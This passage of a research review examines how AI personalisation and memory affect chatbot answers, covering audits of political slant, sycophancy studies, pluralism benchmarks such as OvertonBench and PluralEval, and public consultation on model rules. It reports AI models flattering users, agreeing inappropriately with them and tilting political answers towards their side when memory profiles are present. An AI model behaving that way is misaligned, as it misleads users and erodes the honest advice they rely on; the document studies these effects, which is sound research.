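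The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each setting matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, even when memory has no effect. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They saw all four answers together in random order, without being told which used memory.

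If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the ratings with memory and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the ratings without it, the first result compares

$$\text{average of } |P_i - T_j| \quad\text{with}\quad |T_1 - T_2|$$

The gap between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale) larger than the gap between two answers without it. This comparison measures the size of the difference but not its direction. If two answers were rated 0 without memory and −1 and +1 with it, that would count as a large effect, even though the average hadn't moved. The more important result is therefore that memory moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side.

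That is a very small shift, and few people would notice it. If 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points, then 0.10 is about 0.08 points on a scale from −3 to +3. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer with memory would be further towards the user's side than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory made no difference.

But an average shift of 0.08 points could hide larger changes, since it could mean that every answer moved slightly or that one in twelve moved by a full point. The researchers give two examples of large changes. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. The Ohio answer moved towards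 the user's side by becoming more balanced, so a shift in that direction isn't always a move towards partisanship.

The judges found outright recommendations in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both were in the half of the answers given with memory on, but that would happen about a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

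The design isolates the effect of the memory setting well. Each person is compared with themselves, using the same account and questions over the same few days, so differences between Democrats and Republicans can't explain the result. It also tests the actual product with real histories, unlike most experiments on personalisation. But it may miss some personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and general location even with memory off. The ratings also come only from AI judges, which might have recognised some personalised answers from their details.

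The audit didn't measure whether anyone's opinions or votes changed. It also can't show whether ChatGPT was responding to users' political views or to something associated with them, such as their jobs or interests. Participation was limited to people willing to install an extension and share their answers. The evidence for the shift towards users' own side is moderate (p < 0.05), and the researchers call all the results preliminary, a label they kept when CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) republished the figures on 18 November.

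### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Later experiments have found that memory increases sycophancy in many models.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, for whatever they would normally ask. They then gave several models ten personal dilemmas based on posts to a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers without any history, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model received a student's chats or a memory profile made from them:

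| Model | No history | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

The increases for the first three models are large, but much of each increase may be due to the instruction to personalise the answer that came with the profiles. Ten dilemmas is also a small sample. The result for GPT 5.1 is encouraging because it shows that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

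The students also rated explanations of policies on ten political topics. With the students' chats available, the models' explanations became more similar to the students' views only when the model could infer those views, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This fits with the Princeton result, since ChatGPT can hardly lean towards a user's side without some information associated with that side.

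Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement, all from invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase didn't come simply from having a profile in the prompt.

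The effect was weaker when other text separated the profile from the message. With a long technical conversation in between, the total increase was 2.4 points. The profile's position in the prompt may therefore matter, and a developer can easily change it. But these messages were deliberately difficult and the users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often ChatGPT's memory causes inappropriate agreement in practice.

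Turning chats into a profile may itself contribute to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found that they made models more sycophantic than simply giving them the earlier chats did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern in three of their five models. One plausible reason is that a profile keeps a user's opinions and goals but drops the parts of the chat in which the model questioned them.

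### What users gain from memory

Memory helps most visibly when a request depends on facts the user has already given. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks what they need to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. When it can draw on saved details of the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, it recommends a specific part for one flash and warns that probably no single part will work for both. Memory similarly helps a vegetarian who asks for meal plans, or someone back from a trip who wants a local takeaway.

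OpenAI also reports improvements on its own tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with changes over time. These tests measure whether it uses memory correctly, not whether people prefer the answers or make better decisions. Some evidence suggests that users want the feature. In Dash and colleagues' study, 25 of the 80 people had asked ChatGPT to remember something at least once. Studies of other systems, such as PRISM-X, suggest a modest preference for personalised answers.

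Users' approval can't settle the matter, though, because those who tried the April 2025 update liked that too. It makes more sense to weigh the benefits and harms separately for different kinds of request. Remembering a user's camera or allergy is clearly useful and is unlikely to encourage flattery. A profile can also help when someone asks whether they behaved badly or whether their business plan is sound, but the evidence of excessive agreement is strongest for these requests. For political questions, the measured slant is small, but so is the benefit of tailoring the answer unless the user has asked for it.

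Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest limiting or leaving out the profile when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. This would be easy with a note about the camera and harder with one about someone's fear of failure. If that person asks whether to turn down a promotion, the note is clearly relevant. A good adviser might use it to challenge them, but a model that has learned to please its users is more likely to use it to reassure them that turning the promotion down is fine.

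## Answers and rules that everyone shares: Modular Pluralism and public input

Personalisation can give each user a different answer, but some outputs have to be the same for everyone. A city that explains its plans for car-free streets on its website publishes one text for all residents. A company also has to decide which requests its chatbot refuses, and some of those rules would not work if any user could switch them off. Developers therefore need ways to represent several views in one answer and to choose rules for people who disagree.

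### Modular Pluralism

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, get a range of views from several small models. They made six copies of a seven-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different kind of text: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, from either news outlets or social media. They call these copies community models. When a question arrives, the community models write comments on it, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways:

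1. For Overton pluralism, it combines all six comments into one response.
2. For steerable pluralism, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its response on that.
3. For distributional pluralism, it reads each comment separately and calculates how probable each possible answer is. The method then averages these probabilities, and a service can sample answers from the result.

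If $d_i$ holds the probabilities after comment $i$, the average is

$$d = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to one and can reflect each community's share of the population.

Developers need to choose these weights carefully, because equal weights make the average depend on how people are divided into communities. Suppose one community's comment leads the model to give "expand car-free streets" a probability of 80%, and another's leads it to give 20%. With equal weights, the average is 50%. If a developer splits the first community into two identical ones, the average rises to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani add that such an average estimates public opinion only if the communities divide the population properly, which the audiences of news sites and social media don't do.

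Feng and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives: the larger model alone, the same model with an instruction to reflect diverse values, and a system that consults only the best-fitting community model. The table shows results for versions of the larger model that had gone through preference training:

| Test | Llama 2 13B, best alternative | Llama 2 13B, Modular Pluralism | ChatGPT, best alternative | ChatGPT, Modular Pluralism |
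|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either, % correct | 35.0 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| A US group's most common survey answer, % correct | 45.6 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance from countries' survey answers (lower is better) | 0.322 | 0.286 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

On the survey of countries, the method came even closer, to 0.274, when it used versions of both models without preference training. This fits the later finding that instruction tuning makes models' distributions of answers less realistic.

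Feng and colleagues tested Overton pluralism on a collection of situations, each with a list of relevant values, using a program to check how many of the values each response expressed. Modular Pluralism beat the strongest alternative by 27.8% with Llama and 50.3% with ChatGPT. These are relative gains from a low base, and Llama's responses still expressed only about 15% of the listed values and ChatGPT's about 29%. Human annotators and GPT-4 also judged the method's responses more pluralistic than the alternatives'. Its win rate was 16.5% higher than the best alternative's with one kind of judge and 45.8% with the other, though the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which result belongs to which judge.

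The larger model also leaves out much of what the community models contribute and adds material of its own. On average, only 51.2% of their comments appeared anywhere in the final response, and 33.8% of its sentences had no basis in any comment. Feng and colleagues found no significant bias against left- or right-leaning comments, but a model that drops about half the comments can easily leave out a minority's views.

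The method's most practical advantage is that a developer can add a missing community without retraining the larger model. Adding a model trained on descriptions of Asian culture brought predictions for Japan and India 5.2% closer to real opinion, and adding one trained on descriptions of African culture brought predictions for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7% closer. Someone could also add a model trained on a hate group's posts, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Running six extra models also increases the computation needed for every answer.

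Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train for coverage directly, and their method outscored Modular Pluralism in every configuration they tested. The size of such scores means little, however, because one of Modular Pluralism's scores rose from 31.4 to 60.3 when they changed the program that matches responses to values.

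### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures for an answer that presents several views. Let $O_H$ be the set of views that people hold and $O_M$ the set in the model's answer:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose residents hold four views on car-free streets, and a model gives five, three of which match. Its coverage is 3/4, or 0.75, because it misses one view that residents hold. Its validity is 3/5, or 0.6, because it includes two that no resident holds.

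If the model adds ten more views that nobody holds, its coverage stays at 0.75 but its validity falls to 3/15, or 0.2. A developer who measured only coverage would miss this drop. If the original answer instead repeated two of its matching views in different words, and a program counted the repeats as new, five of seven views would match and validity would rise misleadingly to 0.71.

### OvertonBench: asking people whether an answer represents them

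Both measures need a list of people's views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases the list for its benchmark, OvertonBench, on the responses of 1,208 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions, 15 on political controversies and 45 from PRISM, and each participant answered three. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten views that other people had written.

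The method groups participants who voted alike and treats each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions, and a weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to its group's size.

Gun control, for example, had six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

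Over all the questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. The ranking depended on the subject, since o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on those from PRISM. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

The viewpoints are the weakest part of the benchmark. About 60 people answered each question, and the method sometimes split them into very small groups. On conversion therapy it found 13 viewpoints, two of which accounted for 82% of the participants. The other 11 viewpoints shared the remaining 11 or so people, about one each. Unweighted coverage gives each of these people as much influence as the largest group, though a single supporter is weak evidence that a view is reasonable in Sorensen and colleagues'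 sense.

The weighted score avoids this problem but gives a strange result. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3, at 0.53. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in the largest groups, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, and that this noise could make the threshold of 4 harder to reach.

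Repeating such a study for every new model would be expensive, so they also tested an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It predicted each participant's rating of an answer from that person's written view and ratings of other answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores from people and from the judge on the political questions. But each test used the judge's ratings for only one model and people's ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by the judge's scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people placed seventh, comes first. The judge may still be useful for rough checks during development, but it can't replace the participants.

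### Representation and approval

People can also feel that an answer represents them without liking it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises OvertonBench because its score always rises as an answer adds perspectives. In practice, adding one group's view may lower another group's approval, and a longer answer is harder to read. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found some tension of this kind. People in another study tended to judge the models that represented more viewpoints as more politically slanted. The correlation was −0.41, but with only seven models, that could easily be due to chance.

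The right measure depends on the purpose of the text. A city that wants residents to understand a dispute should care most about coverage and validity. If it wants a statement that all sides can accept, approval matters more, and the best text may leave some arguments out.

### PluralEval: taking views from online discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes people's views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, breaks each comment into single opinions, groups the similar ones and summarises each group. An AI judge then checks which summaries a model's response expresses. The results include recall (coverage) and precision (validity).

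This approach is much cheaper than recruiting participants, and it captures arguments that people made without a researcher's prompting. But Reddit's users are disproportionately male and don't represent the public. A view missing from a thread may still be common elsewhere, so low validity doesn't prove that the model invented views. The AI judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. Its errors mostly came from accepting opinions that were related but different, so measured coverage is probably too high.

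Mundada and colleagues used PluralEval to show that a model covers fewer views after a user reveals their own belief. The model also becomes worse at judging what other people think. In one test on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief. A chatbot could therefore give a good Overton answer to a neutral question but a narrower one to a user who has stated an opinion, even though that user may most need to see the other views.

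### Does listing a view lend it support?

Presenting a view alongside others can make it look more respectable than it is. If an answer on vaccines gave equal space to the scientific consensus and a popular rumour, readers might reasonably conclude that experts were divided. Likewise, listing contempt for a minority among other moral views presents it as one option among several.

The usual reply is that Overton pluralism covers only reasonable views, and only questions that evidence can't settle. OvertonBench follows this principle by using questions that depend on values. A validity check also excludes views the model made up.

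This reply only partly succeeds, because public support alone can make a view count as reasonable under Sorensen and colleagues' definition. A false or cruel belief held by a third of the population would pass. Validity doesn't help either, since people do hold the view. A better answer would describe such a belief as common and explain in the same passage why the evidence is against it. That would inform users about what people think without treating every belief as equally sound. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. That decision needs a separate justification, which measures of coverage can't provide.

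### Rules that users can and cannot change

A chatbot can describe several views in one answer, but it has to either help with a dangerous request or refuse. *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) considers how much of a model's behaviour individuals should be able to choose. Personalisation can make a model more useful and give people more control, especially those poorly served by a model fitted to average preferences. It can also invade their privacy, make them dependent on the model, reinforce their biases and deepen political divisions. The paper therefore proposes that governments set restrictions for everyone, that companies can add their own, and that users personalise the model within both.

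OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, uses a similar division. As revised in October 2026, it separates defaults that a user may change from boundaries that no user may change. The length and tone of an answer are natural defaults, because a customer who wants a single sentence about sleep can have it without affecting the customer who wants a plan. Help with making a biological weapon is a natural boundary, because it would endanger people other than the user choosing the setting.

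Other cases are harder, particularly when a rule protects users from themselves. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the users who rewarded harmful advice were the ones a rule against it would have protected. User ratings can't settle where to set such a limit, as the GPT-4o episode also suggests. If a company decides alone, a few employees set limits for a very large public, which is the main argument for consulting people about the rules.

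### Two consultations on written rules

Anthropic tried this with Collective Constitutional AI, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described in 2024. A constitution here is a list of principles that developers use to train a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups voters using a method OvertonBench later adapted. The researchers then trained a model on the principles that had broad support across the groups. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

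The votes therefore changed a research model's behaviour as well as its written rules. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody directly tested whether the method represents more viewpoints, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a collective constitution preserves disagreement. A principle needed wide agreement to be included, so the process was bound to leave out the questions that divided people most. This is reasonable for rules that everyone must share, though the resulting consensus does not show the full range of public opinion.

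OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec started from existing rules. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their preferences with what the Spec required. The two mostly matched, and where they didn't, the company considered changes and adopted some. Participants could influence particular rules, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements led to changes.

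### Sending an AI representative

Consultations take time, and some decisions involve technical knowledge or confidential information that the public doesn't have. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI representatives could take part on people's behalf. The 746 participants came from a pool representative of the US by age, gender, ethnicity and politics. They divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

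Each participant tried three processes in random order:

| Process | What the participant did | How the budget was decided | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI | Gave an interview | One model wrote it, using the interview and four invented ones | 6.1 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview | The person's agent discussed it with four others, and a further model drafted it | 6.9 |
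| Direct discussion | Joined the discussion | The person discussed it with four agents, and a further model drafted it | 7.6 |

People liked taking part themselves best, but preferred a representative to a single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between a single AI and taking part in person, on the most favourable of their three measures. Representatives closed only about half of the gap on the direct comparison in the table, and about 40% on ratings that people gave during the process. They closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

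Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." The discussions also changed participants' own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent did. Someone who sends an agent has less chance to reconsider their views, and giving people that chance is one of the main reasons to hold a discussion.

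### Which representatives get their way?

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented invented people. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each person had wanted. If $p_k$ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority $k$ and $g_k$ is the group's final percentage,

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - g_k|$$

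Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got four equal shares would score $100 - \frac{1}{2}(15+5+5+15) = 80$.

Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. Agents also gained influence by stating the percentages they wanted, and gained more by stating them honestly than by exaggerating. That is encouraging, since labellers in ordinary preference training can gain by misreporting their views, as voters can under the Borda count. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had the least.

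In a real consultation, these differences would give people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a more persuasive model, more say than others with equally good reasons. Participants also preferred being represented more strongly when their agents were less cooperative, so people may well choose aggressive agents even if they aren't trying to manipulate the result. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, or having small committees of agents revise one another's proposals, but they haven't tested either idea.

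The trial also didn't combine the views of the 746 people. Each discussion included one real participant, or that person's agent, and four agents that spoke for invented people. These four agents may not behave like members of the public. In an earlier test with invented people, agents drafted rules for large groups of AI agents, and all 1,000 discussions ended in agreement at the first opportunity. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because a fixed total forces people to disagree.

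*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used agents built from real respondents' records to imitate a 2017 consultation in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Before any discussion, support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across the simulated panels. The agents failed to reproduce either the real panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed, and debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel. An agent that has just interviewed its user has better information than these did, but an interview still can't show how that person would have responded to an argument they never heard.
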